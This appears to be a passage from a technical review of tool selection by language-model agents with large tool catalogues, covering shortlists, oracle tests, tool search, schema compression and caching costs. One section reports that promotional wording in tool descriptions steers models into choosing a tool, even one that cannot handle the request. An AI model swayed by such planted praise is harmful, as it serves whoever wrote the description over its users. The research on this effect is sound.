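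The models tested did choose wrong tools, but much of their loss came from answers that were partly right. GPT-5.4 chose exactly the right set of tools for 39% of requests with 51 tools in the catalogue and 17% with 584, and partly right answers accounted for most of the drop. With 584 tools, 69% of requests still got at least one valid tool, which is enough for a user who wants one email sent. Precision better reflects what that user would notice, and it fell by 8 points. This drop reflects real confusion and probably understates it somewhat, because a larger catalogue has more valid tools to choose from.

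To check whether harder requests had caused the decline, Gillespie and Perry followed 731 requests whose intended tool was present at every catalogue size. F1 still fell from 58.2% to 43.3%. But the number of valid tools also grows for these requests, and the check does not remove the effect of that growth.

### The oracle test

To find out why accuracy falls, Gillespie and Perry gave GPT-5.4 an "oracle" shortlist containing every valid tool. They added random other tools so that the list always had 20.

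| GPT-5.4 with | F1 at 51 tools | F1 at 584 tools | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| the full list | 58.2 | 42.1 | −16.1 |
| an embedding shortlist | 64.7 | 52.5 | −12.2 |
| the oracle shortlist | 79.0 | 68.8 | −10.2 |

They identify two separate problems in these numbers. The retrieval gap is the 16 points between the embedding shortlist and the oracle at 584 tools, which they expect better retrievers to recover. The confusion gap is the 10 points that the oracle itself loses. They conclude that better retrieval cannot recover these points, since the oracle's list always contains the right tools.

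Neither label fits very well, because the oracle list has 20 tools at every catalogue size and its random fillers do not become more similar to the right tools as the catalogue grows. The number of valid tools the model has to name does grow. Gillespie and Perry acknowledge that this accounts for part of the decline, and they cite the drop in precision from 68% to 60% as proof of true confusion. But that drop occurred with the full list. With the embedding shortlist, GPT-5.4's precision hardly moved (73.7% at 51 tools, 72.5% at 584), and Sonnet's fell from 80.4% to 78.3%. Most of the 10-point decline probably reflects the longer list of acceptable answers.

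The retrieval gap was already 14 points at 51 tools, so it has little to do with scale, and missing tools are not its main cause. The shortlist contained no valid tool for about 9% of requests. If those requests had scored as well as the oracle's average, overall F1 would have risen by about 6 points. The other 10 points come partly from shortlists that included one valid tool but left out another, and partly from the similar tools that a vector search returns alongside the right one, which are harder to tell apart than random tools. A better retriever would fix the omissions, but the shortlisted tools would still be similar.

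### Other ways to narrow the list

Gillespie and Perry ran several other methods on the full catalogue, all with GPT-5.4 making the final choice.

| Method, at 584 tools | F1 |
|---|---|
| Embedding shortlist of 20 tools | 52.5 |
| OpenAI's tool search, in which the model loads groups of tools | 50.3 |
| Embedding shortlist of 5 agents, with all their tools | 49.1 |
| Shortlist from a retriever fine-tuned on ToolRet's training data | 48.7 |
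| Hierarchical routing: the model picks agents, then tools within them | 47.9 |
| Full list | 42.1 |
| BM25 shortlist of 20 tools | 32.8 |

Shortlisting tools with BM25 did worse than giving the model the full list at every size, because office tools share so much vocabulary. The fine-tuned retriever is much smaller than OpenAI's embedding model and was trained mostly on web interfaces, so its result is weak evidence of how well fine-tuning on a company's own tools would work. It also runs locally in about 2 milliseconds, compared with about 50 for a call to the embedding service.

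Hierarchical routing failed at its first step, where the model chooses agents. It picked only 1.2 on average, even though the prompt asked it to be generous, and for 17% of requests it left out the right agent, an error the second step cannot correct. Embedding retrieval has the same weakness when it chooses an agent from its profile, and searching the individual tools worked better there too.

### Real requests

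The second data set consists of 1,435 requests in which the assistant's actual users did not name a tool. For each, a GPT-5.4 shortlister proposed five candidates. Three linguists rated every candidate as best, also valid or not applicable, and could add other tools. A label counted if at least two linguists agreed on it. The linguists often disagreed about which tool was best, but for 94% of the requests they had at least one valid tool in common.

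| Full catalogue, real requests | Full list | Shortlist of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 27.9 | 44.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 36.2 | 46.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.2 | 45.5 |

In most conditions, scores on real requests are 10 to 15 points lower than on synthetic ones. Real users misspell words, type fragments and leave their aims unclear. The labels may also be too strict, because the linguists went outside the five candidates in only 13 cases, and a valid tool that neither they nor GPT-5.4 thought of counts as a mistake. The shortlist helps at least as much as it does on synthetic requests and nearly erases the differences between the models. Still, 40% of real requests got no correct tool with the shortlist, compared with 20% of synthetic ones.

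The benefit of a shortlist is less clear at 120 tools. It added 10.7 points for GPT-5.4 but only 1.3 for Sonnet, so a strong model does almost as well with the full list at that size.

### General-purpose agents absorb specific requests

The most common error with the full list was sending a specific request to a general-purpose agent. This happened in 19% of GPT-5.4's choices at 584 tools, about half of its wrong ones. An agent described as helping with everyday questions fits almost any request a little, so it looks like a safe choice when the specific tool is one of 583 others.

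With the shortlist, the share fell to 4%. A vague description is rarely among the 20 closest to a specific request, so the general agent is usually not on the shortlist. But choices of a tool for an unrelated kind of task rose from 14% to 17%, and mix-ups between similar tools stayed at about 3%.

This may explain why the shortlist gained only 3.1 points at 584 tools on the 731 requests that Gillespie and Perry followed across all catalogue sizes, compared with 10.4 on all requests. Those 731 requests need tools from the few agents in the smallest catalogue, which include the general assistant and the two search agents. A general agent is more often the right answer for such requests, and a shortlist that drops it can do harm. The paper does not test this explanation.

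A related failure is not calling a tool at all. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026), which tests models on cloud-administration tools, reports that the share of requests for which the model made no call rose from 8% to 19% as tool definitions took up more of the context. Calls to the wrong tool and malformed calls also increased.

### Position in the list

The order of the tools affects a language model's choice. An embedding shortlist puts the best match first. When Gillespie and Perry shuffled the shortlist, its average gain over the full list shrank from 8.8 points to 6.8. Shuffling the oracle's list, which had put the valid tools first, lowered its score by 3.8 points, so the ceiling in the oracle test is about 4 points too high.

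*LongFuncEval* (Kate, Pedapati and colleagues, 2025) found stronger effects, which did not always favour early positions. It took 858 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool calls, and added random tools until the definitions filled between 8,192 tokens (about 49 tools) and 120,000 tokens (about 741 tools). It put the right tool at one of five depths and counted a call only if the arguments were also correct.

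On the leaderboard's simplest tasks, GPT-4o scored 94% in its best condition and about 75% in its worst, while Llama-3.1-70B fell from 93% to about 20%. With 741 tools, the small model BitAgent-8B scored between 12% and 57% depending only on where the right tool appeared in the list. BitAgent, Llama-3.1-70B and ToolACE-8B generally did better when the right tool came late in the list. Granite-3.1-8B did worst when the right tool was in the middle.

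Mistral-large stopped producing usable calls at the longest setting. Asked for the area of a triangle, it worked out the answer in prose instead of calling a tool. In another task it wrote `prime_factors` for the tool named `get_prime_factors`. The added tools were random, so the models failed even without near-duplicates to confuse them. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and GPT-4o's performance fell much less, which suggests that stronger models cope better.

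### Praise in the descriptions

A tool's position in the list can also influence the choice, and so can whoever writes its description. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) tested pairs of competing tools and found that, when the descriptions were identical, two small OpenAI models chose the first tool more often than the second by 72 percentage points. The direction of this order effect varied between models, and the effect was largest when the descriptions gave no reason to prefer either tool. When one of five tools had sales language in its description, DeepSeek, o4-mini and GPT-5.4-mini picked it in every trial, whatever its position. Claude picked it in 47% of trials, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

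Praise could even lead a model to choose a tool whose stated limit was too small for the request. The model was given this limit in the text, so it failed to check a precondition.

Such effects can appear even when no one is cheating. *BiasBusters* (2025) studies equivalent tools from different providers and finds that small differences in phrasing or metadata shift which one a model chooses. This kind of bias matters a great deal to the provider whose tool is passed over, but it would not show up in Gillespie and Perry's scoring, where choosing Gmail over Outlook does not lower precision.

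### Why long lists are hard

*Overwhelmed by Choice* (Lin, Seth and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of the number of options separately from the effect of prompt length. Its tasks are multiple-choice questions from fields other than tool selection, such as diagnosis from hospital records, with 5 to 160 options and one right answer. Accuracy fell steadily as options were added in every family of open models tested. Adding up to 7,520 irrelevant tokens to the prompt had a much smaller effect. It lowered three models' accuracy by 2.5 to 6.5 points on average on the diagnosis task, and two of the three did slightly better with it on a question-answering task.

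Each option's score was the probability that the model would write its number. As the list grew, the wrong options' scores stayed fairly stable while the right option's score fell sharply. Models also leaned towards early options, and a right answer placed later was less able to displace an early favourite. This preference did not follow the models' attention, the weights that determine how much each new token draws on each earlier one, since two models with very different attention patterns both favoured the front of the list.

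Two remedies each added roughly 20 points at 160 options with Llama-3.1-8B. One has the model choose within small groups and then among the winners. The other shuffles the options several times and combines the answers. The first resembles the hierarchical routing that did badly at Superhuman, but the model reads every option before it discards any, whereas Gillespie and Perry's router discarded whole agents after reading only their profiles. Both remedies need extra model calls.

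Chen (2026), in *Looking Is Not Picking*, examined the attention of three small open models as they chose a tool. In 80% of 198 failures on real leaderboard tasks, the model attended more to the right tool than to any other, compared with 21% expected by chance. So the model had usually found the right definition but still named a different tool.

Chen then tried to repair the 198 failures. Moving the right tool to the top of the list fixed 18% of them, and listing it twice fixed 17%. Increasing the model's attention to the right definition fixed 91% and made only 2.7% of the previously correct choices wrong. A different change to the model's internal state also fixed 91%, mostly the same failures. Chen concludes that the model has difficulty turning what it has read into a choice.

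These repairs require knowing the answer. A version that doesn't uses the attention weights to decide between tools when the model is unsure, and it raised the rate of correct tool names from 78.0% to 89.9%. It helped much less with getting the whole call right, including the arguments. Forcing the model to write the chosen name made the arguments worse, and overall accuracy was 19 points below that of the unaided model. Giving the model the choice as a one-line hint raised accuracy by 1.8 points, which is within the noise. In a test with several steps per task, the method lowered accuracy by 27 points. It also needs access to attention weights, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not provide.

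The lists in Chen's main tests had around five tools, so the finding may not carry over to a list of 584. But it fits with Lin and colleagues' results, since in both cases the model was shown the right option and failed to choose it when comparing the options.

### Does it help to think first?

A language model can reason before it writes the tool's name. In *Brief Is Better*, Qi (2026) tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on 200 leaderboard tasks with two to four functions each and capped its reasoning at lengths from 0 to 512 tokens. The table shows the share of all tasks with each outcome.

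| Reasoning tokens | Correct call | Wrong function | Invented function | Wrong arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.0% | 30.5% | 3.0% | 19.5% |
| 32 | 64.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% | 32.0% |
| 256 | 25.0% | 28.0% | 18.0% | 27.5% |

Thirty-two tokens are enough to settle the function with a sentence such as "I can use Heron's formula". Wrong arguments became more common at that length because more calls had the right function and could then fail on their arguments. With 256 tokens, the longer reasoning led the model to other functions, including ones that don't exist. In one task about weather data, it ended up calling `photosynthesis.process`. The larger Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern, rising from 40.5% to 82.5% and then falling to 18.0%.

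Qi also had the model begin its reasoning with the function's name and key arguments. This worked as well as 32 tokens of free-form reasoning, and the model invented no functions. A finer search found that the best reasoning length was 8 to 16 tokens.

The collapse at longer lengths may be specific to these models. They always used the whole token budget, so the test cut off their reasoning before it was complete. Phi-3-mini, which often stopped by itself, also got worse after 32 tokens but still scored higher than it did without reasoning. Current reasoning models are trained to reason at length, so the 256-token result should not be applied to them.

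A short list is also easier to choose from. With Llama-3.1-8B, Lin and colleagues tried step-by-step reasoning, self-criticism, worked examples and comparing options in pairs. Some of these methods raised accuracy, but with all of them accuracy still fell as the number of options grew. In *LongFuncEval*, the reasoning model QwQ-32B scored 91% on the simplest tasks. With 741 tools it scored 45% or less, depending on the correct tool's position in the list, which was better than Llama-3.1-70B but far worse than GPT-4o, a model that does not reason before answering.

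### Larger catalogues and newer models

Sorathiya, Zhang and Akhbari (2026), working at Amazon, extended the test to thousands of tools in *Enrich-Retrieve-Rank*. They gave the small model Nova Micro 100 requests from ToolRet with catalogues of 10 to 7,278 tools. Its first choice was correct for 85% of requests with the smallest catalogue and 12% with the largest. When the same model ranked a BM25 shortlist of 15 tools instead, its accuracy fell from 81% to 39%. The shortlist became the more accurate method once the catalogue passed about 500 tools.

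The 12% figure is partly a result of truncation. From 5,000 tools up, the definitions no longer all fitted in the model's input, so the test cut the list off in alphabetical order. At full size, it dropped 4,023 of the 7,278 tools without telling the model. Below the size at which the shortlist became more accurate, the full list did about as well. On a set of 332 tools from AppWorld, the model chose correctly for 76% of requests with the full list and 74% with the shortlist.

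At Superhuman the shortlist did better even with 51 tools, so there is no general threshold. The catalogues differ in how much their tools overlap, which probably matters as much as their size. Kher and colleagues found a similar exception on a banking test, where the full list beat every version of their shortlist for GPT-5.4 and Grok-4, by at least 3.4 and 2.1 points respectively. OpenAI suggests fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn, and *Tool search tool*, another page of Anthropic's documentation, reports that Claude's choices get worse at 30 to 50 tools.

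There is little evidence on models from the second half of 2026. *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B with the full list in November. The model completed nine of ten tasks with 42 tools and again with 200, but the definitions of 2,000 tools did not fit in its context. With only ten tasks, each run once, the test could easily have missed a decline as large as the one at Superhuman.

*Δτ-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on a set of tools that changes from version to version, found the opposite error to Gillespie and Perry's. Codex with GPT-5.5 retrieved 90% of the relevant tools, but only 20% of the tools it retrieved were relevant. Gillespie and Perry count the calls a model makes, and an unnecessary call can do damage, whereas a model in *Δτ-Bench* is only collecting candidates and loses little by taking too many. Restricting the candidates to the task's domain helped the models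 identify the right tools, much as a shortlist does. None of these experiments includes GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so the effect of a list of several hundred tools on the strongest models' performance is still unmeasured.

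## Shortlists and searches that the model runs itself

With a shortlist, the chance that the model calls the right tool is the product of two probabilities:

$$P(\text{right tool called}) = P(\text{shown}) \times P(\text{chosen} \mid \text{shown})$$

A longer shortlist is more likely to include the right tool, but it also gives the model more wrong ones to confuse it with. Lumer, Subbiah and colleagues (2024) point out in *Toolshed* that giving a model a shortlist of k tools is the same as giving it k tools in total. Developers therefore need to know how well their model handles 20 tools to predict how it will handle a shortlist of 20. A test with 20 arbitrary tools would slightly overestimate its performance, because a ranking tends to put similar tools together.

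### Correcting for chance

The chance-corrected score of Repantis and colleagues makes it possible to compare shortlists from catalogues of different sizes:

$$\text{score} = \log_2 \frac{P_{\text{observed}}}{P_{\text{random}}}$$

For a request that needs one tool, a random shortlist of five from a catalogue of 50 contains the right tool 10% of the time, so a perfect ranking scores $\log_2 10$, or 3.3 bits. With 500 tools, the chance falls to 1% and the maximum score rises to 6.6 bits. A score of zero means the ranking does no better than chance.

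Repantis, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The 99% Success Paradox*, work out what happens as the list grows. If a longer list finds no more right tools, doubling its length doubles the chance rate and costs one bit. The ranking could keep its score only by doubling its success rate too, which is impossible once that rate is above 50%. If R of the N tools would each do the job, the chance rate for a list of k tools is

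$$P_{\text{random}} = 1 - \binom{N-R}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}$$

When four of 58 tools are suitable, a random five include at least one of them 31% of the time, and a random 20 do so 83% of the time. The best possible score is then 1.7 bits for five tools, 0.28 for 20 and zero for all 58. The score measures only the ranking, not how well a model chooses from the tools it receives, and a list of all 58 needs no ranking. The score's fall to zero therefore doesn't explain why agents struggle when they receive every definition at once, although the paper argues that it does.

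The score alone also can't determine how long the list should be. In the test with 370 functions and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the list of one scored 7.9 bits and the list of five scored 6.0, but Claude chose the right tool more often with the list of five.

### Choosing the length for each request

Repantis and colleagues used the score to train a small program that decides how many tools to show for each request. The program goes down the ranked list one tool at a time and stops or continues based on the similarity scores so far, its position and the size of the catalogue. If the right tool is in the list when it stops, the reward is $\log_2(N/k)$, where $N$ is the number of tools in the catalogue and $k$ is the number shown. Otherwise the reward is zero. With 370 functions, the reward for a list that contains the right tool is 8.5 after one tool, 6.2 after five and 2.9 after 50.

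The table gives coverage, which is the share of requests with the right tool on the list.

| Test | Average length, variable list | Coverage, variable list | Coverage, fixed lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 370 functions, BM25 ranking | 7.4 | 90.3% | 87.5% with 20 tools, 90.8% with 50 |
| 370 functions, embedding ranking | 1.4 | 85.0% | 97.5% with 5 tools |
| ToolBench, 50 candidates per request, embedding ranking | 4.4 | 61.9% | 64.7% with 5 tools, 77.3% with 20 |

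In the first test, the program did nearly as well with about seven tools as a list of 50 did. With the embedding ranking, it stopped much too early, and a fixed list of five would have done far better. The chance correction also mattered less than the headline result suggests. In the first test, a simpler reward that ignored the size of the catalogue reached 88.9% with 6.4 tools, and its difference from the corrected reward was within the noise of three runs. But on ToolBench, the simpler reward made the program stop after 1.5 tools on average and find only 47.6%.

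On ToolBench, the right tool ranked between sixth and twentieth for 76 of the 600 test requests, so a fixed list of five missed all of them. The variable list included the right tool for 16.7% of these, or about 13 requests. But it stopped too early on about 30 requests whose tool ranked second to fifth, which the fixed list covered. For another 136 requests, the tool ranked below twentieth, and the program found almost none of these tools. A better ranking would probably help these requests more than a better stopping rule.

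To test whether short lists help the model choose, Repantis and colleagues retrained the program on the 370 functions with a slightly different setting, and its lists shrank to 2.2 tools on average. When the right tool was on the list, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked it 93.1% of the time, compared with 87.1% from a fixed list of five. The two percentages cover different requests, because a very short list contains the right tool mostly when the request is easy. Over all requests, the model picked the right tool 73.3% of the time with the fixed list and 71.7% with the shorter lists.

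For the 23 requests whose tool ranked second to fifth, a five-tool list always included the right tool, and Claude picked it 60.9% of the time. The variable lists included it for only 62.3% of these requests. When it was there, Claude picked it 76.8% of the time, which comes to 48% overall. Claude often picked the wrong tool from five, but leaving the right tool out lowered accuracy more. Claude could not ask for more tools in this test, and an agent that could would lose less from a short list.

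### Showing only the best match

*RAG-MCP* (Gan and Sun, 2025) ranks MCP servers by their similarity to the task and gives the model only the top one. On web-search tasks with qwen-max, this led to the correct server 43.13% of the time, compared with 18.20% after simple keyword filtering and 13.62% with all the descriptions in the prompt.

The threefold gain is weak evidence for shortlists in general. The test covers one kind of task, with 20 trials per method. The prompts with all the descriptions averaged only about 2,100 tokens, enough for perhaps a few dozen short descriptions, so something besides the length of the list probably limited the model's accuracy. Even the best method chose wrongly more than half the time. In a separate stress test, the success rate was above 90% for the first 30 or so positions in the pool of servers, but most attempts failed beyond about position 100.

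*Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026) reports better results from ranking 121 tools from five MCP servers by vector similarity. The top three tools included a correct one for 97.1% of requests. The catalogue was small, however, and a ranking that does well on it may still fail on thousands of tools, as ToolRet's low scores show.

### The model writes its own query

All of these lists start from the user's words. "Debug the file" requires reading a file, editing code and running a command, and a single search on that sentence is unlikely to find tools for all three. In *MCP-Zero* (Fei, Zheng and Feng, 2025), the model instead asks for a tool whenever it needs one. The system prompt tells it to write a short block with a `server` field, which names a platform or area, and a `tool` field, which names an operation and its target. For "now cancel it", a model that has read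 the conversation could write "online shop" and "cancel an order".

The system compares the `server` field with the description of each server, and also with a longer summary that a language model wrote in advance, and keeps the higher similarity. Within the best servers, it compares the `tool` field with each tool's description and ranks the tools by

$$\text{score} = (s_{\text{server}} \times s_{\text{tool}}) \times \max(s_{\text{server}}, s_{\text{tool}})$$

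The last factor favours tools with one very strong match. Suppose one tool has a server similarity of 0.6 and a tool similarity of 0.8, while another has 0.7 for both. Multiplying only the two similarities would put the second tool slightly ahead (0.49 against 0.48), but the full formula puts the first ahead (0.384 against 0.343). The model receives the best match, judges whether it fits, and can rewrite its request and search again.

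Fei and colleagues tested this on API-Bank, a set of conversations involving 48 tools. Searching with the user's own words ranked the right tool first 71.6% of the time. When a model wrote the search request, the right tool came first at least 95% of the time for each of the three models tested. This is good evidence that many misses in embedding retrieval come from the wording of the query.

Compared with the full list, the search improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 69.2% to 95.2%, but GPT-4.1 only from 94.7% to 95.2%. When the list contained only the tools for the relevant domain, both models did slightly better with that full list than with the search.

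The API-Bank test skipped MCP-Zero's server-matching step because API-Bank has no servers. Lumer, Nizar and colleagues did test that step, and MCP-Zero found the right agents less often than their joint index of agents and tools did.

### Deferred loading, step by step

Commercial systems now offer the same idea under the name of tool search. The developer marks tools as deferred, which keeps their definitions out of the model's context until a search brings them in. With Anthropic's version, a request goes like this:

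1. The developer's application sends all the definitions to Anthropic's servers, up to 10,000 of them deferred.
2. The model's context begins with a search tool and the few tools that the developer did not defer. Anthropic suggests keeping the three to five most used tools loaded.
3. When the model needs something else, it calls the search tool with a query that it writes itself, such as "cancel order".
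4. The server searches the names, descriptions and arguments of the deferred tools and returns up to five matches, unless the model asks for more. Their full definitions then enter the conversation.
5. The model calls one of these tools, or searches again. The definitions stay in the conversation, so the model can reuse the tools later without another search.

The model can search with BM25 or a regular expression, a pattern that the text must match exactly. The pattern `cancel.*order` matches `cancel_order`, but a pattern containing "refund" matches nothing if the definitions don't contain that word. Developers who want a vector search can supply their own search tool.

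OpenAI's developer guide *Tool search* recommends sorting tools into groups of fewer than ten. The model begins with only the name and description of each group and loads the groups it selects. This is more like choosing between agents than searching text, since the model picks from a list of profiles. If a developer defers a single tool without a group, its name and description stay in the context and only its schema is deferred. The developer's application can also run the search, for example when the available tools depend on the customer.

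Microsoft's *Tool search* describes a version that works with any model. The agent starts with two tools, `tool_search` and `call_tool`. Many agent programs reject a call to a tool that wasn't on the original list, so the agent calls `call_tool` with the name and arguments of the tool it found.

Coding agents use similar methods. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven such systems, reports that Codex uses a BM25 search for MCP tools by default. Claude Code combines keyword search with direct selection by name. Hermes uses search only when the definitions of its MCP and plug-in tools would fill more than 10% of the context.

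### Does searching beat the full list?

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* reported that tool search raised accuracy on internal tests with large tool libraries from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4, and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Claude Opus 4.5. The post does not give the number of tools or tasks. The newer model gained much less, which fits Fei and colleagues' result that a model already good at reading the full list gains little from search.

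OpenAI released tool search with GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026 (The Next Web, 2026). On 250 tasks from MCP Atlas, a benchmark of work with real servers, the model was equally accurate with and without tool search when all 36 servers were switched on, but tool search used 47% fewer tokens (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT-5.4*). At Superhuman, the same model scored about 8 points higher with OpenAI's tool search than with the full list of 584 tools, so the benefit also varies with the catalogue and the test.

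Microsoft found that searching for tools could be considerably less accurate than giving the model the full list. Its search missed tools whose descriptions were generic, such as "manage" or "REST API", or described the implementation instead of what a user would want. Microsoft then let developers add text used only for search, such as "dashboard data" and "SQL report" for a tool named `execute_query`. Tuning this text raised the share of successful searches by about 56% and overall accuracy by about 55%, to within about 4% of the full list's accuracy. If those are relative changes, the untuned search was only a little over 60% as accurate as the full list.

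On ToolRet, Microsoft's search had a recall at 10 of 46.0% for web services, 39.6% for code functions and 41.4% for custom applications. BM25's recall was between 24.6% and 32.4%. These searches used the benchmark's requests as queries, so the results measure the index, not the model's skill at writing queries. A model that rewrites the request might do better, as in MCP-Zero.

The worst published result for Anthropic's search comes from Arcade.dev, which sells a competing way to connect agents to tools. While the feature was in beta, Arcade loaded 4,027 tools and ran 25 simple tasks, such as sending an email or posting a message in Slack. The right tool appeared in the search results for 14 tasks (56%) with regular expressions and 16 (64%) with BM25. Arcade did not test whether Claude would then choose the tool or fill in its arguments.

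With 25 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the BM25 figure is about 45% to 80%. Strict scoring may also account for some of the failures. One task expected `Youtube_SearchVideos`, and Arcade counted `Youtube_SearchForVideos` as a miss, though it probably does the same job. Other failures are harder to explain that way, such as not finding `Slack_SendMessage` for a request to post a message to Slack. The test is small and comes from a competitor, but Microsoft's experience with untuned descriptions makes a high miss rate on a large catalogue plausible.

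### How a model's own search fails

A model that starts without the tool it needs may not realise that it can search for one. It may tell the user that the task is impossible, or answer from memory. *Toolshed*, by Lumer and colleagues, cites an early example from the original API-Bank experiments, in which GPT-4 often did not call the search tool it had. The paper's own system therefore runs a search for every request, whether or not the model asks for one. Newer models are trained to search, and OpenAI says it has trained its models mainly to search groups of tools and MCP servers. Microsoft still advises developers to tell the agent to search before it concludes that a capability is missing. Anthropic suggests adding a line to the system prompt that names the kinds of tools available.

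The model may also search for the wrong thing. It has to guess the catalogue's vocabulary before it has seen the catalogue, and in OpenAI's system it cannot see a tool at all if it guesses the wrong group. Clear group descriptions help, as do shared prefixes in tool names, which let one search for "github" return many related tools. Fei and colleagues found that a single worked example of a request also helped a little. They think it taught the model to write phrases like `filesystem_read`, which resemble the documentation, instead of "read the file".

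Finally, the model may stop too soon. A search nearly always returns something, so the model has to notice when none of the five results fits. In Repantis and colleagues' ToolBench test, the right tool ranked below fifth for 35% of requests, so an agent using those rankings would often need a second query or a longer list. An empty result is easier to notice, but the model can mistake it for proof that no such tool exists.

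*ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 47 tasks in simulated applications with more than 300 tools. With every tool definition in its context, the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, completed 55.3% of the tasks, while human volunteers completed 93.6%. GPT-5.1 often gave up politely after an error when it could have tried to recover. These agents had the full list of tools, so searching did not cause the failures, but an agent that gives up after an error would probably also give up after a fruitless search. In the same benchmark, sending a message can require unblocking the contact first, so an agent that had searched only for "send message" would have to search again after the first call failed.

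Keeping the most used tools loaded avoids all three failures for everyday requests, and Microsoft's system does this automatically for each user. Search is then used for the rarely needed tools. Microsoft's examples include replacing a security credential and recovering a failed software release, where missing the right tool can have serious consequences. Arcade's 25 tasks were all everyday ones, so its results give little evidence of how well search handles such cases.

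## What tool definitions cost in the context

Tool definitions take up room in the context that the model needs for the conversation, and they add to the price and processing time of each request. Tool search keeps them out of the context, so how much it helps depends on how much room, money and time they would have used. Prompt caching, which lets a provider reuse its work on repeated text, makes repeated definitions cheaper and faster to process, but they still take up just as much room.

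### How much room definitions take

Anthropic reports that the 58 tools of five popular MCP servers take up about 55,000 tokens before the user has typed anything. Jira's server would add about 17,000, and the company has seen definitions reach 134,000 tokens in its own work. Partee and colleagues put Arcade's whole catalogue at about 1.76 million tokens, more than any model they tested could hold in context. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) describes a much smaller case, an MCP server for flying drones.

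| Catalogue | Tools | Tokens | Tokens per tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub server | 35 | 26,000 | 740 |
| Slack server | 11 | 21,000 | 1,900 |
| Sentry, Grafana and Splunk servers | 12 | 8,000 | 670 |
| All five servers | 58 | 55,000 | 950 |
| Drone server | 98 | 23,000 | 235 |
| Arcade | 8,252 | 1,760,000 | 213 |

A Slack tool definition is about nine times as long as an average one at Arcade, so the number of tools is a poor guide to how much context their definitions take up.

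Partee and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna, which accepts up to 922,000 tokens of input, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna*. About 4,300 of Arcade's tools would fill that limit. If a request exceeds 272,000 tokens, or about 1,280 such tools, OpenAI doubles the input price for the whole request.

Tool definitions fill smaller windows much sooner. The drone server's definitions took up 60% to 73% of the 32,768-token window of models running on a laptop, although the models did not call 39 of the 98 tools in any scored trial. In *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud*, the full list of cloud-administration tools stopped fitting at 752 tools.

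### Compressing the schemas

Writing the same definitions in fewer tokens can save room. Sakizli (2026), in *Tool-Schema Compression Enables Agentic RAG Under Constrained Context Budgets*, tested this with 28 tools and 100 questions about an invented company. The agent had to fit both the tool definitions and passages from the company's documents into one context window. The definitions took about 11,000 tokens in their original JSON, and compression halved that.

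With a window of 8,192 tokens, the original definitions did not fit, and eight models answered 2.6% of questions correctly on average. Compressing the definitions left room for a passage or two, and the average rose to 23.1%. With 16,384 tokens, compression made room for about 26 passages instead of nine, but the median change across 14 models was a loss of one point. With 32,768 tokens, four of the five models tested scored within a point of their result with the original definitions.

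The test shows that long definitions crowd out other text, but it gives almost no evidence about choosing tools. On questions that required a specific tool, the models scored 1.3% with the original definitions and 2.2% with the compressed ones. Most of the gain came from questions that had no answer or that a single passage could answer.

Sakizli also wrote the compression program and describes it in a companion paper, Sakizli (2026), *TSCG*. The program applies fixed rules without a model. For example, it replaces JSON with plainer text, picks separators that take few tokens and removes filler words. A stronger setting also removes the descriptions. Removing them made no difference on the company questions, but a real catalogue with similar tools would lose the text that a selector needs to tell them apart.

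The savings depend on the provider. The program used 50.1% fewer tokens than the company's own method of passing tools to the model with Claude Sonnet 4, 11.4% fewer with GPT-5.2 and 6.2% fewer with GPT-4o. OpenAI's interface probably already writes the definitions compactly, which would leave less to remove.

The effect on accuracy also varies. The table gives results on 100 tasks with 43 tools.

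| Model | Provider's own format | Full JSON pasted as text | Compressed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90.0% | 70.0% | 95.0% |
| GPT-4o | 70.0% | 55.0% | 79.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.4% | 98.2% | 91.6% |

GPT-5.2 scored higher when it received the tools as text, but compression removed part of that gain. Several small models show the same pattern more strongly. With 50 tools, Mistral 7B rose from 30.0% to 75.3%, but compression lowered scores in this group by 7 to 23 points compared with uncompressed text. Compression is therefore a reasonable way to fit more tools into a small context window, but it does not reliably improve a model's choices.

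### Prompt caching

Before a model writes its first token, it computes numbers called key and value tensors for every token in its context. An agent sends the same tool definitions with every request, so without caching the provider repeats this work each time. With caching, according to OpenAI's developer documentation, the provider stores the tensors and reuses them when a new request begins with exactly the same text. Definitions are easy to reuse because they come near the start of the context.

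Anthropic's *Prompt caching* sets out the prices. Storing text costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and reading it back costs 0.1 times that price on most models, 0.05 on Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.025 on Claude Fable 5.2. The stored copy lasts five minutes, and each use renews it. If the definitions have $D$ tokens, the session has $n$ requests, the input price is $p$ and the multiplier for reading is $r$, the definitions cost

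$$\text{without caching: } nDp \qquad\qquad \text{with caching: } Dp\,\bigl(1.25 + r(n-1)\bigr)$$

With $r = 0.1$, caching is cheaper from the second request on (1.35 against 2).

An agent with 100 tools of 213 tokens each, Arcade's average, sends 21,300 tokens of definitions with every request, or about 511,000 tokens over a session of 24 requests. GPT-5.6 Luna costs $0.20 per million input tokens and $0.02 per million cached tokens, so the definitions cost about $0.10 without caching. With caching, they cost $0.004 in the first request and $0.010 in the other 23 together, or about $0.014 in all. OpenAI charges 1.25 times the input price for text it stores in the cache, which raises the total to about $0.015.

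The same session costs more on Anthropic's models, but caching saves a larger share of the cost. These figures assume that a definition has the same number of tokens for every model, which is only roughly true.

| Model | Input price per million tokens | Definitions, no caching | Definitions, with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 | $0.10 | $0.015 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $1.02 | $0.10 |
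| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $2.04 | $0.20 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $4.09 | $0.31 |

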